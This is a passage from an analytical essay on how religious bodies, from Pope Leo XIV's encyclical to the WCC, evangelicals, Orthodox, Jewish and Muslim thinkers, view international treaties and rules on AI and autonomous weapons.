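The word newspapers quoted most from the encyclical is "disarming", which Leo applies to AI in paragraph 110. He had used it on the evening of his election, when he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square a peace that is "unarmed and disarming". Since he deals with war separately, in paragraph 200, he seems to mean more than removing AI from weapons. This wider meaning is attractive but less precise. In diplomacy, disarmament means that states give up specified arms under agreed conditions, often with inspections. A government can tell whether it has done that, but it is much harder to tell whether it has disarmed its AI in the moral sense.

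Leo asks for a shared international framework on the use of AI in war (paragraph 200) and for reform of the United Nations (paragraph 226). The proposed framework fits closely with the talks in Geneva. Earlier popes also taught that the UN needs reform, and Leo connects that teaching to AI.

### Frameworks and treaties

These passages are not a request for a general AI treaty. Francis named the legal instrument he wanted, but Leo names the purposes and the kinds of institution and leaves governments to decide what form the rules should take.

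The difference matters because a "framework" can be binding or voluntary. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention* is a binding treaty, whereas the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is a set of voluntary guidelines. A government that rejected every binding rule on AI could still say it supports a framework, but not that it supports the treaty Francis asked for.

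Leo does not repeat Francis's request for a treaty, but popes do not cancel their predecessors' appeals by leaving them out. A treaty would be a good way to provide what Leo describes, and it may be the only way that would work for a slower pace or a shared framework for war. Catholic treaty advocates can reasonably argue that Francis proposed a treaty and Leo has strengthened the reasons for one. Their position is weakened by the fact that Leo's encyclical, the more authoritative document, contains a less definite request than Francis made. An opponent can answer that a Catholic may accept everything the encyclical says about governance and still prefer national laws.

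One can only guess why Leo chose the broader wording. Popes write encyclicals to last, and an appeal for a particular instrument can soon look dated. He may also have wanted to avoid a direct quarrel with the US government, which opposes global rules. A simpler explanation is that he cared most about what AI does to people and left the choice of instrument to lay experts, as Booth suggested the Church should perhaps do.

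### Leo's speeches since the encyclical

Leo has returned to AI often since May 2026, mostly when addressing audiences that help make rules. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* reported that his 8 July message to the AI for Good summit, a UN event in Geneva, drew on the encyclical and again asked for dialogue. His message to the 2025 summit was more specific, encouraging participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI", based on human dignity and fundamental freedoms. That phrase fits the doctrine of subsidiarity well because it includes both local and global authorities, but it doesn't mention a treaty either.

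In August, Leo XIV's (2026) *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* described AI as "one of the defining questions of our age". The meeting's theme was human dignity and AI, and its topics included "control". In many countries, a government needs the votes of national legislators like these to ratify a treaty. A few days after the address, Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, reported the pope's warning that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" that deepens inequality.

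The charge of colonialism affects the design of a treaty as well as the case for one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries may keep nuclear weapons and all other parties promise never to acquire them. Governments without these weapons have complained about this for decades. An AI treaty that let today's leaders in AI keep their most capable systems and forbade everyone else to catch up would repeat this arrangement, and poorer countries could fairly call it colonial. If Leo's warning is right, a treaty needs to share the benefits of AI, or at least access to it, along with the restrictions. Francis's wish that drafters hear the poor supports the same conclusion.

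On 25 September, three days after President Trump attacked AI oversight at the UN General Assembly, Leo visited the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Leo did not treat the United Nations as a threat, but news reports led with his moral argument rather than institutions. He lamented that people celebrate AI while discarding human dignity in the name of efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity 'discarded'*). He also said that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*). Euronews' *Pope* (2026) gave most prominence to his insistence that AI must serve people and not "become an instrument of domination and injustice". The main theme of Catholic Culture's *The future depends on respecting the dignity of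 the human person* was dignity.

We can infer a little from the choice of UNESCO about the kind of international body Leo is comfortable with. In 2021 its member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which includes a call to avoid mass surveillance and social scoring. UNESCO can advise governments and publish their progress, but it cannot punish them. There is therefore no reason to fear that it will become a world state, but powerful governments also have no reason to fear defying it.

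Leo came closest to a programme for institutions when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October. According to Catholic World News, in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the humans behind them.

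This last point matters for law because, if an AI system were a legal person, a company could try to blame the system for harm and deny its own fault. A treaty that places duties on states and companies works only if there is always a human being or a human organisation to hold to account. Leo's remark on institutions goes beyond the usual appeal for more ethical reflection, and suggests that another list of principles would not help much. He did not say in that report what powers the new institutions should have, which is the point on which Catholics who favour a world authority disagree with those who fear one.

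### The Holy See and autonomous weapons

In the same address, Leo encouraged states to take steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, about two weeks before states met in Geneva. Papal policy on these weapons is far more specific than on AI in general, and much older. The Holy See was among the first to call for a ban when parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014. Its diplomats have since asked for a legally binding instrument, and for a moratorium on the weapons until states agree on one.

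The moral argument is that killing a person can be justified, if at all, only by a judgment that someone makes and answers for. Francis wrote in the peace message that an autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject, because the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms. Without a human judgment, nobody is responsible for the death. He therefore considered it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". He also wrote that remote control systems had weakened people's sense of the devastation their weapons cause and of their own responsibility for using them.

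Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a machine does not panic or take revenge, and that it might eventually tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened young soldier can. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The Vatican's argument does not depend on the machines being inaccurate, so better technology would not answer it. But it requires Catholics to accept that using a weapon can be wrong even when it would kill fewer innocent people, and many people will find this hard to accept. A more practical argument for a ban, which does not rely on any theory of moral agency, is that cheap autonomous weapons would let a small group kill on a large scale without having to persuade an army to obey.

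"Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition. An officer who has eight seconds to approve each target on a screen is technically in control. A treaty would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have, and whether a human must approve each attack or may approve attacks across a whole area for several hours. Governments disagree on these details even where they all accept the principle.

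The Holy See is only an observer in the UN General Assembly, so it could not vote in December 2024, when 166 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and three opposed it. It is a full party to the weapons convention, where the consensus rule gives it the same formal standing as the United States. The rule has not helped the Holy See, however, because it lets a party block an agreement but not force one, and the November 2026 meeting produced no mandate to negotiate a binding text.

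Vatican diplomats have experience with treaties negotiated outside the same convention. When it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of willing states negotiated a separate treaty, and the Holy See was among the first to ratify it. The Holy See was then one of the few countries that led the negotiations for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In 2017 it signed and ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day it opened for signature.

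Those treaties show roughly what a ban can do without the great powers. The mine ban led to the destruction of tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and even some governments that stayed out largely stopped using mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia withdrew in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared an invasion. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban. An autonomous weapons treaty on this model would probably make the weapons less respectable and harder to buy, without removing them from the armies most able to build them. The model would work even less well for a treaty on general AI, because one or two countries that stayed out could have most of the leading laboratories.

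### Is the encyclical too vague, or too trusting?

*Magnifica Humanitas* is open to the charge of vagueness because it does not make clear what a government would have to do to violate it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lists chemicals and the dates by which countries must stop producing them, so an official can tell whether a country has complied. Leo gives no such list, so a minister could read paragraph 106, agree that AI needs laws and a slower pace, and change nothing. Weigel's complaint that Benedict did not explain how his world authority would work applies equally to Leo's frameworks. The vagueness is arguably also convenient for AI companies, whose executives can praise the letter and even speak at its launch without accepting any particular limit.

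The usual reply is that a pope teaches and does not legislate. *Rerum Novarum* is a good precedent. In 1891 Leo XIII insisted that wages must be enough to support a frugal worker. He did not draft a law or name a sum, and any sum would have been useless within a generation. Over the following decades, Catholic unions and political parties helped turn the principle into laws that suited their own countries.

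That is a reasonable defence of the genre, but less so of its pace. Social Catholics had forty years between *Rerum Novarum* and *Quadragesimo Anno* to work out what the first had meant, whereas AI systems change in months. If Leo is right that development is going too fast, then waiting for lay Catholics to supply the details carries risks, and he could reduce them without writing a treaty himself. The Holy See already makes precise demands on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats, rather than an encyclical, could set out equally precise demands on, for example, mass surveillance or the independent testing of the most capable systems.

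Other readers will think that Leo trusts institutions too much. In paragraph 226 he calls for UN reform, but two thirds of the member states must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States, Russia and China can therefore each block it. Relying on a reformed UN to govern AI means relying on the governments least likely to accept limits. Reform might also give the UN more power without improving it, and Booth's complaints about its record on abortion would then matter more.

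Leo can answer that he asks for reform because he does not trust the institutions as they are, and that he also wants them to respect the diversity of peoples and the principle of subsidiarity. The critic has to trust someone too, because if no public institution can check the companies and armies that build advanced AI, the public must rely on their good intentions, which have proved no more reliable than the United Nations. This reply is strong against a critic who wants no rules but weaker against one who wants national rules, since a parliament is a public institution that voters can remove. That critic has to explain only what a parliament could do about a dangerous system in another country.

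Other critics think the slower pace is itself a mistake, and the US government has already rejected a pause. If AI helps scientists find a cure for a disease two years sooner, then a two-year delay harms the people who would have been cured in that time, even if nobody can identify them. Francis acknowledged AI's benefits and hoped that it would improve agriculture, education and the lives of whole nations. Whether the slower pace is justified depends on how likely the serious harms are and how much testing would reduce them. These are factual questions on which a pope has no special authority. Leo can fairly insist that the people deciding consider everyone who may be harmed, and not only those who stand to profit.

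## Protestant and Orthodox churches on international AI rules

Protestant and Orthodox Christians have no office comparable to the papacy, so their official views on AI are spread across the statements of many separate bodies. The World Council of Churches (WCC) has called for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and, less formally, for governments to cooperate in regulating AI. The large evangelical bodies in the United States have mostly called for ethical care and American laws. In their main statements, none of these Protestant and Orthodox bodies has called for a general AI treaty as definitely as Pope Francis did in 2023.

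The World Council of Churches (WCC) has 356 member churches with more than 580 million Christians. The Church of England and the Ecumenical Patriarchate were among its founders in 1948, and the Moscow Patriarchate joined in 1961. The Southern Baptist Convention is not a member. WCC committees usually decide by consensus, so their statements are some evidence of what both Orthodox and Protestant delegates could accept, though any member church can still disagree.

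### A ban on autonomous weapons

In November 2022 the executive committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC) called for the urgent adoption of an international pre-emptive ban on developing fully autonomous weapons (*WCC statement urges that technologies are placed at the service of people*, 2022). A pre-emptive ban is one that states agree to before armies commonly use the weapons, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

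The WCC had already joined a Catholic peace group, Pax Christi Northern California, and a Buddhist movement, Soka Gakkai International, in a plea against the same weapons. The signatories were concerned about lethal force in policing as well as in war (Ekklesia, 2021). A protocol from the Geneva talks would probably not cover policing, because the convention under which states are meeting deals with armed conflict.

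Jerry Pillay, the South African minister who is general secretary of the World Council of Churches (WCC), addressed the issue in a speech to the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace (*WCC general secretary address*, 2026). He argued on theological grounds that letting a machine decide to kill or injure undermines the "God-given dignity of every human being". He wants people to be able to interrupt the weapon at any stage, its operators to understand what it can and cannot do, and a human to answer for any harm, since a machine cannot suffer punishment or reflect on its wrongdoing.

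The accountability argument is close to Francis's. The dignity argument adds that victims are owed another person's judgment before they are killed. This need not rule out artillery, because a gunner chooses where to fire a shell, whereas an autonomous weapon may select a person no soldier had in mind. Landmines do the same in a cruder way, and many churches campaigned against those too.

### The 2026 joint statement on AI in warfare

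In June 2026 the WCC supported a much broader restriction by signing a joint statement on military AI. Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* puts the number of other signatories at some 200 groups and entities. The signatories released the statement on 15 June, as informal UN talks on military AI opened in Geneva.

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) concerns the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The signatories want states to stop using AI tools in targeting, stop exporting them for that purpose, and disclose how they use AI in current wars. They also want technology companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law.

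These demands cover software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. The signatories argue that the officer's approval means little when the software produces targets faster than anyone can check them. They cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, but concede that AI's precise role in those attacks remains unclear.

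The statement's signatories appeal to the existing law of war rather than asking for a new treaty. Under that law, attackers must tell civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. For companies, the signatories rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. In the World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), Peter Prove, who directs the WCC's international affairs commission, linked the signature to the WCC's campaign for a ban on "killer robots". But a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover most of the software in the statement.

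The statement is also hard to reconcile with Pillay's speech. Pillay treats meaningful human control as a standard a weapon could meet, while the signatories say it is not possible with these technologies in their current form. Both can be right if the technology improves. Diplomats drafting a treaty would still have to choose between the two positions, because a rule requiring human approval would permit the targeting software the signatories want halted.

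The joint statement contains no theological argument, which is understandable given that secular organisations also signed it. It accuses Israel of genocide in Gaza, a charge that Israel rejects and that some WCC member churches would probably not endorse.

### Rules for AI in general

The World Council of Churches' (WCC) most authoritative statement on AI as a whole came from its central committee, which governs it between assemblies. In June 2023 the committee expressed concern about the lack of effective regulation and invited member churches to press "their governments for swift action", according to the WCC's *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023). The appeal seeks action from national governments and does not rule out a treaty among them.

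Pillay went further in his 2026 speech, saying he was "deeply concerned by the lack of uniform global regulation" and wanted responsible governments to regulate AI in cooperation with one another. Uniform regulation would go beyond even the Council of Europe's convention, which lets each party choose how to cover private companies. But Pillay did not name a treaty or describe an enforcement body. As with Francis and Leo, the more authoritative document (the committee's statement) contains the less definite request.

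Leaders of the World Council of Churches (WCC) worry about both companies and governments. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the German Lutheran bishop who moderates the central committee, wants effective mechanisms to protect freedom from data corporations whose monopoly power he calls "virtually uncontrollable". His comments appear in the WCC's *What kind of world are we hoping to build?* (2026), a response to Leo's encyclical. Pillay listed surveillance by authoritarian states among the earliest harmful uses of AI. Their statements support regulation, but neither explained how to keep an international regulator from acquiring similar powers, which is what opponents of regulation fear most.

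The WCC has also discussed superintelligence, though its discussion was not a policy statement or an endorsement of a halt treaty. In February 2026, more than 200 people attended an online panel with Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. According to the WCC's *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026), the panel considered whether a rules-based international order could limit the AI race between the United States and China. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, said that theologians should in principle welcome technology that relieves suffering, but should ask who benefits in the long run.

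Some churches have focused on domestic questions about AI. In February 2024 the Church of England's General Synod overwhelmingly approved a motion on the "dignity and value of purposeful work", paid or unpaid, at a time when AI is changing employment. Supporters argued that work has been a God-given part of human life since the Garden of Eden (Church of England, 2024). The motion did not address weapons or treaties, so it supports neither side of the treaty dispute. In Switzerland, five Protestant, Catholic and evangelical bodies issued ten ethical guidelines, arguing that churches and society should base their use of AI on human dignity rather than technical capability (Christian Daily International, *Swiss churches across five traditions issue joint ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

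### Southern Baptists and the National Association of Evangelicals

Southern Baptists began writing about AI early, and in 2019 their public policy agency, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), published an evangelical statement of principles. More than 60 pastors, professors and other leaders signed it, including several past presidents of the Southern Baptist Convention. The signatories denied that anyone can delegate moral responsibility in war to a machine. WCC leaders start from almost the same premise and conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons. The evangelical signatories instead accepted AI in war under just-war principles and thought it might reduce the loss of life.

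The Convention itself adopted a resolution in June 2023. Its messengers, as Southern Baptists call their delegates, asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI and affirmed that "God alone has the power to create life", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They addressed both government and industry leaders but did not say whether the rules should be national or international, so the resolution takes no position on an AI treaty. Richard Land, who led the ERLC for 25 years, describes such resolutions as a serious indicator of consensus in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023).

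The newer Brentwood Statement of June 2026, published by the Convention's publishing house, Lifeway Christian Resources (2026), offers advice for ministers. It urges Christians to resist pursuing efficiency and convenience regardless of the consequences. None of its advice requires a position on international law.

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which represents many smaller American denominations, has been more specific about legislation. It argues that AI policy must protect every person's dignity because God made human beings in his image (Genesis 1:26–27). On its policy page, the NAE asks for "wise and ethical policies at both state and federal levels". In 2025 it opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. It also supported a federal bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

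These are all domestic measures, and most suit the problem. An American court can hear a deepfake victim's claim without an international body, as long as the person responsible is within its jurisdiction. But the image of God is a reason to protect foreigners as well as Americans, so the theology does not explain why the NAE asks only for domestic measures. A simpler explanation is that the NAE lobbies in Washington and responds to bills before Congress.

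### Quakers and the Orthodox patriarchates

Quakers have had a recognised role at the United Nations since 1948, and their offices in Geneva and New York bring diplomats together for private conversations. The offices held such conversations in their work on landmines and child soldiers. They represent Quakers at the UN but cannot issue doctrine for them.

The Quakers' traditional peace testimony, which dates from the seventeenth century, is a refusal of all war. A Quaker who holds to it can support a ban on autonomous weapons as a step toward disarmament, but for a different reason from Pillay's. If killing in war is always wrong, human control of the weapon does not make the killing right. The testimony is less helpful on civilian AI, where a Quaker would have to argue from equality or truthfulness instead.

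The Orthodox patriarchates have written more about war and globalisation in general than about the legal form of AI rules. In 2016 Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew convened a council in Crete that condemned war and weapons of mass destruction. Ten of the fourteen Orthodox churches generally recognised at the time took part. Bartholomew has also long supported international action on the environment, and in 2021 he joined Pope Francis and the Archbishop of Canterbury in an appeal before the UN climate summit in Glasgow. He is clearly comfortable with agreements among states, but his climate appeal is not a position on an AI treaty.

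The Moscow Patriarchate's bishops adopted a statement of social teaching in 2000. They accepted international cooperation but feared that globalisation would let powerful countries and transnational corporations dominate everyone else. In a 2013 text they insisted that citizens must be free to refuse electronic identity documents. A Russian Orthodox believer could use these texts to support limits on foreign AI companies, and also to oppose a worldwide register of who uses AI. Neither text settles whether states should sign an AI treaty. If the Patriarchate called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons, it would also contradict the Russian government, its close ally.

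### What the signatories of joint appeals endorsed

Christian leaders have gone furthest in appeals they signed as individuals. On 21 May 2025 a group of mostly evangelical Americans wrote to President Trump. They included Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders, Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, and Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God in the United States. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they suggested an advisory council, or a similar role for an existing agency, with religious believers and ethicists taking part, but they did not ask for a treaty.

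The religious leaders who wrote to Trump warning about AI still wanted its development to speed up. They hoped to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and said of the race, "We must win." They set one limit, opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their theology was mainly about providence. They believed God had put Trump in office to guide AI, and told him so in words from the Book of Esther, in which a queen uses her position to save her people.

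Five months later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the signatories include Moore; Walter Kim, the president of the NAE; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures.

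A person who signs the statement endorses a prohibition with two conditions for ending it. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, how anyone would verify it, or whose public must agree. One government could adopt it as national law, or several could write it into a treaty. Advocates of a halt treaty can argue that only a treaty would work, but that is an inference from the statement, and neither Kim nor Moore endorsed it by signing.

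Kim's comment is milder than the statement. He warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which does not rule out building it with them. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". In the same comment he repeated a sentence from the letter to Trump almost word for word, so he evidently saw no conflict between the letter and the statement.

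The letter and the statement may be compatible if the United States bans superintelligence and concentrates on tools that help cure diseases, as long as no rival builds a superintelligence. If a Chinese laboratory looked likely to build one, someone who had signed both would have to give up either the goal of winning the race or the prohibition. An agreement between the two countries, with verification, would avoid this choice. Together, the letter and the statement therefore give a reason for a treaty that neither group of signatories stated.

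On 23 October, a day after the superintelligence statement came out, Kim and Moore signed another text in Rome with other Christian and Jewish leaders. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes them calling superintelligence a "collective moral red line" that humans must not cross until they agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. The text appeals to humanity's conscience and again names no legal instrument. In a separate article, one signatory, Kristine Torjesen of the faith and science organisation BioLogos, asked the international community to ban AI that wages war autonomously.

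Participants met again in Athens in 2026, where they reaffirmed five ethical principles and started a programme to train religious leaders and assess AI systems. *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, the National Association of Evangelicals' (NAE) account of the meeting, mentions no treaty. Kim's signatures carry more weight than a private believer's because he leads the NAE, but they do not by themselves commit its member denominations to the prohibition.

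### Why some churches look beyond national law

Part of the difference comes from the organisations' histories. The churches that founded the WCC had just lived through a world war and wanted a stronger international order. The WCC's international affairs commission helped to shape the article on religious freedom in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This history helps explain why the council takes its concerns about weapons to Geneva. The Church of England has another route because it is the established church, and 26 of its bishops may sit in the House of Lords and speak on legislation directly.

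American evangelicals more often start from the duty to respect their own government. One resolution in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), written for the 250th anniversary of the United States, cites Romans 13 on honouring governing authorities and thanks God for his hand in the nation's founding. Some evangelicals also distrust concentrated power because they see people as sinful, or expect a future world ruler to be the Antichrist.

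Romans 13 alone cannot justify limiting AI rules to national law. Paul wrote it to Christians in Rome, whose empire ruled many nations, and he did not say how large a legitimate government may be. He wrote that rulers punish wrongdoing, and a treaty can help them do this when the wrongdoer is abroad. Evangelicals have accepted that reasoning for conventional weapons. In 2012 the National Association of Evangelicals published a letter titled "Toward a Robust and Effective Arms Trade Treaty", a year before the UN General Assembly adopted a binding treaty on the arms trade.

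## Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and Bahá'í positions

Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and Bahá'í leaders have signed ethical pledges on AI, and a few of their organisations want binding rules on weapons. None of the leading bodies in these traditions appears to have called for a binding treaty on AI in general. Believers who want one have to argue from older teachings about courts, agreements and harm, from which other believers can draw different conclusions. Bahá'ís have the most to say about world institutions, because their leader endorsed a world federation in the 1930s.

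### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Leaders from all five traditions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. The full text is in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A hospital that used AI to rank patients for surgery, for example, would have to be able to explain the ranking, check it for bias and name a person who answers for mistakes. The pledge uses the term "algor-ethics" for building ethics into a system from the start of its design.

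The Rome Call for AI Ethics describes values, principles and "in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable, and calls for new forms of regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It does not say which cases need laws, or whether those laws should be national or international.

The first Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. One was Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz, who sits on the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The other was Sheikh al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the secretary general of a Muslim organisation called the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The Vatican (2023) had announced the forum's president, the jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah, as the Muslim signatory, but he sent a video address instead.

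At the end of the ceremony, which was held to sign a voluntary pledge, the participants issued a joint statement calling voluntary regulation "insufficient" for a technology advancing so fast and so widely. They added that international regulation must promote transparency and compliance with clear ethical principles, according to Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023). This is probably the strongest support for international AI rules that Jewish and Muslim leaders have given together, although "international regulation" need not mean a treaty.

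Leaders of Asian religions joined the Rome Call in Hiroshima in July 2024. USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024) mentions Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* adds Sikh and Shinto groups. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven religions and sixteen new signatories. It describes the Rome Call as "representative of most people on the planet", because 85 percent of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed. This conclusion does not follow, because a Hindu leader who signs has no authority to commit a billion other Hindus, most of whom have presumably never heard of the pledge.

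The Hiroshima participants also added a page on generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* calls for users to be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and for standards for certifying where digital content comes from. It sets no penalties and names no body to check compliance.

A labelling rule shows how such a pledge differs from a treaty. If a company that had signed the Rome Call released a video generator with unlabelled output, the academy could complain in public and customers might care, but no court would hear a case based on the pledge. Under a treaty with the same rule, each state would owe it to the others to make labelling compulsory at home, and a company that broke its country's law could be fined. A state that failed to pass the law would be breaching international law, though the other parties might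 have little means of enforcing the treaty.

Tech Monitor calls the Rome Call a "symbolic, non-legally-binding commitment", but such commitments can still be useful. Companies cannot join a treaty between states, but they can quickly sign a pledge, as the software firm Salesforce did in October 2025. The president of the Pontifical Academy for Life described this as "translating ethics into practice" (Pontifical Academy for Life, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). A pledge can also prepare the way for law. The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and two binding covenants covering much of the same ground in 1966, though eighteen years would be a long time to wait in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

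### Judaism

Rabbinic tradition gives Jews 613 commandments and all humanity, as the descendants of Noah, seven. Six of these Noahide laws are prohibitions, including those on murder and theft, and the seventh is a duty to set up courts. This duty is the most useful Jewish idea for a debate on common rules because it applies to non-Jews and concerns institutions as well as private conduct.

Two medieval authorities disagreed about what the duty includes. Maimonides thought people must appoint judges in every district to enforce the other six laws. Nahmanides thought they must also maintain a civil law covering matters such as fraud, wages and injuries. On his reading, a society that let AI companies injure people and gave the victims no way to sue would be failing in a duty that every nation has.

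It is less clear whether the duty extends beyond national courts. Maimonides had in mind judges for each district, who could deal with a biased hiring system in Haifa more easily than a dangerous AI system on another continent. A rabbi could argue that if local courts cannot reach the wrongdoer, nations must agree on a court that can. But this argument would go beyond the older sources, which do not describe a human court above the nations. In the vision of peace in Isaiah 2:4, the nations remain separate and God judges between them.

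The rabbis were also ambivalent about rulers. Jewish supporters of an AI treaty can quote a sage in the Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE, who tells people to pray for the government because without fear of it they would swallow each other alive. Opponents can quote another sage, who warns one chapter earlier that those in power befriend people only for their own benefit. Some Jewish readings of the Tower of Babel also warn about enforced uniformity.

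Rabbinic authority depends on argument. In a Talmudic story, a heavenly voice sides with one rabbi against his colleagues, and another rabbi replies that the law is "not in heaven", so the majority of scholars must decide. Rabbi Pinchas Goldschmidt, president of the Conference of European Rabbis, cites this phrase in arguing that human beings, not ChatGPT, should rule on difficult questions of Jewish law. The story also helps explain why no rabbi can issue "the Jewish position" on a treaty.

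Goldschmidt, in *The creeping dangers of AI*, sets out a more general worry about AI's effect on the image of God in human beings. Jewish thinkers have identified that image with the freedom to choose or, like Maimonides, with the intellect. He reports the argument that AI endangers both, because people type a prompt instead of weighing a question themselves. Yet he welcomes AI in medicine and manufacturing, and ends with a Hasidic teaching that the world is developing for the good. Writing while the European Union was finishing its code of practice on AI, he noted that European governments were beginning to recognize the urgency of regulation, but the only ban he asks for is on smartphones in schools.

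Weisz was more concerned with safety when he spoke at the 2023 signing. He told the legend of the golem, a clay giant that a community brought to life for its defence and that then ran amok. In every golem story, he said, someone has to destroy or dismantle the creature in the end. He concluded that people may accept the risks of an invention if there are appropriate safeguards. Deuteronomy 22:8 sets a rule of this kind, requiring anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. The builder must do this before an accident happens, and good intentions do not excuse him. The rule is a strong precedent for mandatory AI testing, although a global testing rule would be harder to enforce than a parapet rule, which a town council can enforce.

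Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace, has come closest to asking for binding law. In the organisation's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), he argues that profit will always make technology move faster than ethics, so religious leaders need to act before people become "too intoxicated by the tools". He wants them to work with particular national or regional governments that can turn ethical guidelines into "hard legislation", though he admits that religious leaders "have not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action". This approach would start with laws passed by willing governments, as with the EU's AI Act, and a treaty might follow later.

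Jewish leaders took a stronger position on superintelligence in the 2025 Rome statement they signed with evangelicals, calling it a red line. The abstract of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) says governments, businesses and people of faith all have a duty to keep AI under responsible human control, but it does not mention a treaty. Neither the Chief Rabbinate of Israel nor the Conference of European Rabbis appears to have taken a position on one.

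### Islam

In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, and they object that human beings will cause corruption and shed blood. Many modern Muslims understand the word as "trustee" or "steward", and *khilafa* as humanity's trusteeship over creation. The same word gives us "caliph" and "caliphate", but Muslims who write about technology usually mean trusteeship. A trustee may use what he has received but must account for it to its owner. So a developer cannot defend a harmful AI system by saying that he built it and owns it.

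The Qur'an also praises believers who conduct their affairs by consultation, or *shura* (42:38). This principle counts against AI rules that a few companies or powerful states write alone, and it fits Pope Francis's wish that the drafters of a treaty listen to the poor. But Muslim scholars have long disagreed about whether a ruler must follow the advice he receives. If he need not, a government could consult widely and then ignore the advice, and the principle would add little to a treaty.

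The teaching on agreements is more definite. In Qur'an 5:1, God commands believers to fulfil their contracts, and 9:4 extends this to treaties with pagans who have honoured them. The classic example is the truce of Hudaybiyya in 628, in which Muhammad agreed to send back Meccans who joined him without their guardians' permission. While the two sides were still settling the terms, a convert called Abu Jandal arrived in chains and begged for protection, but Muhammad sent him back.

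Muslim jurists did not conclude from this that treaties bind forever or regardless of what the other side does. Under Qur'an 8:58, a Muslim ruler who fears treachery may end an agreement, but must do so openly. The rule resembles the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also gives Muslims a reason to want verification, because a government that can check its partner's conduct has less need to act on fear alone.

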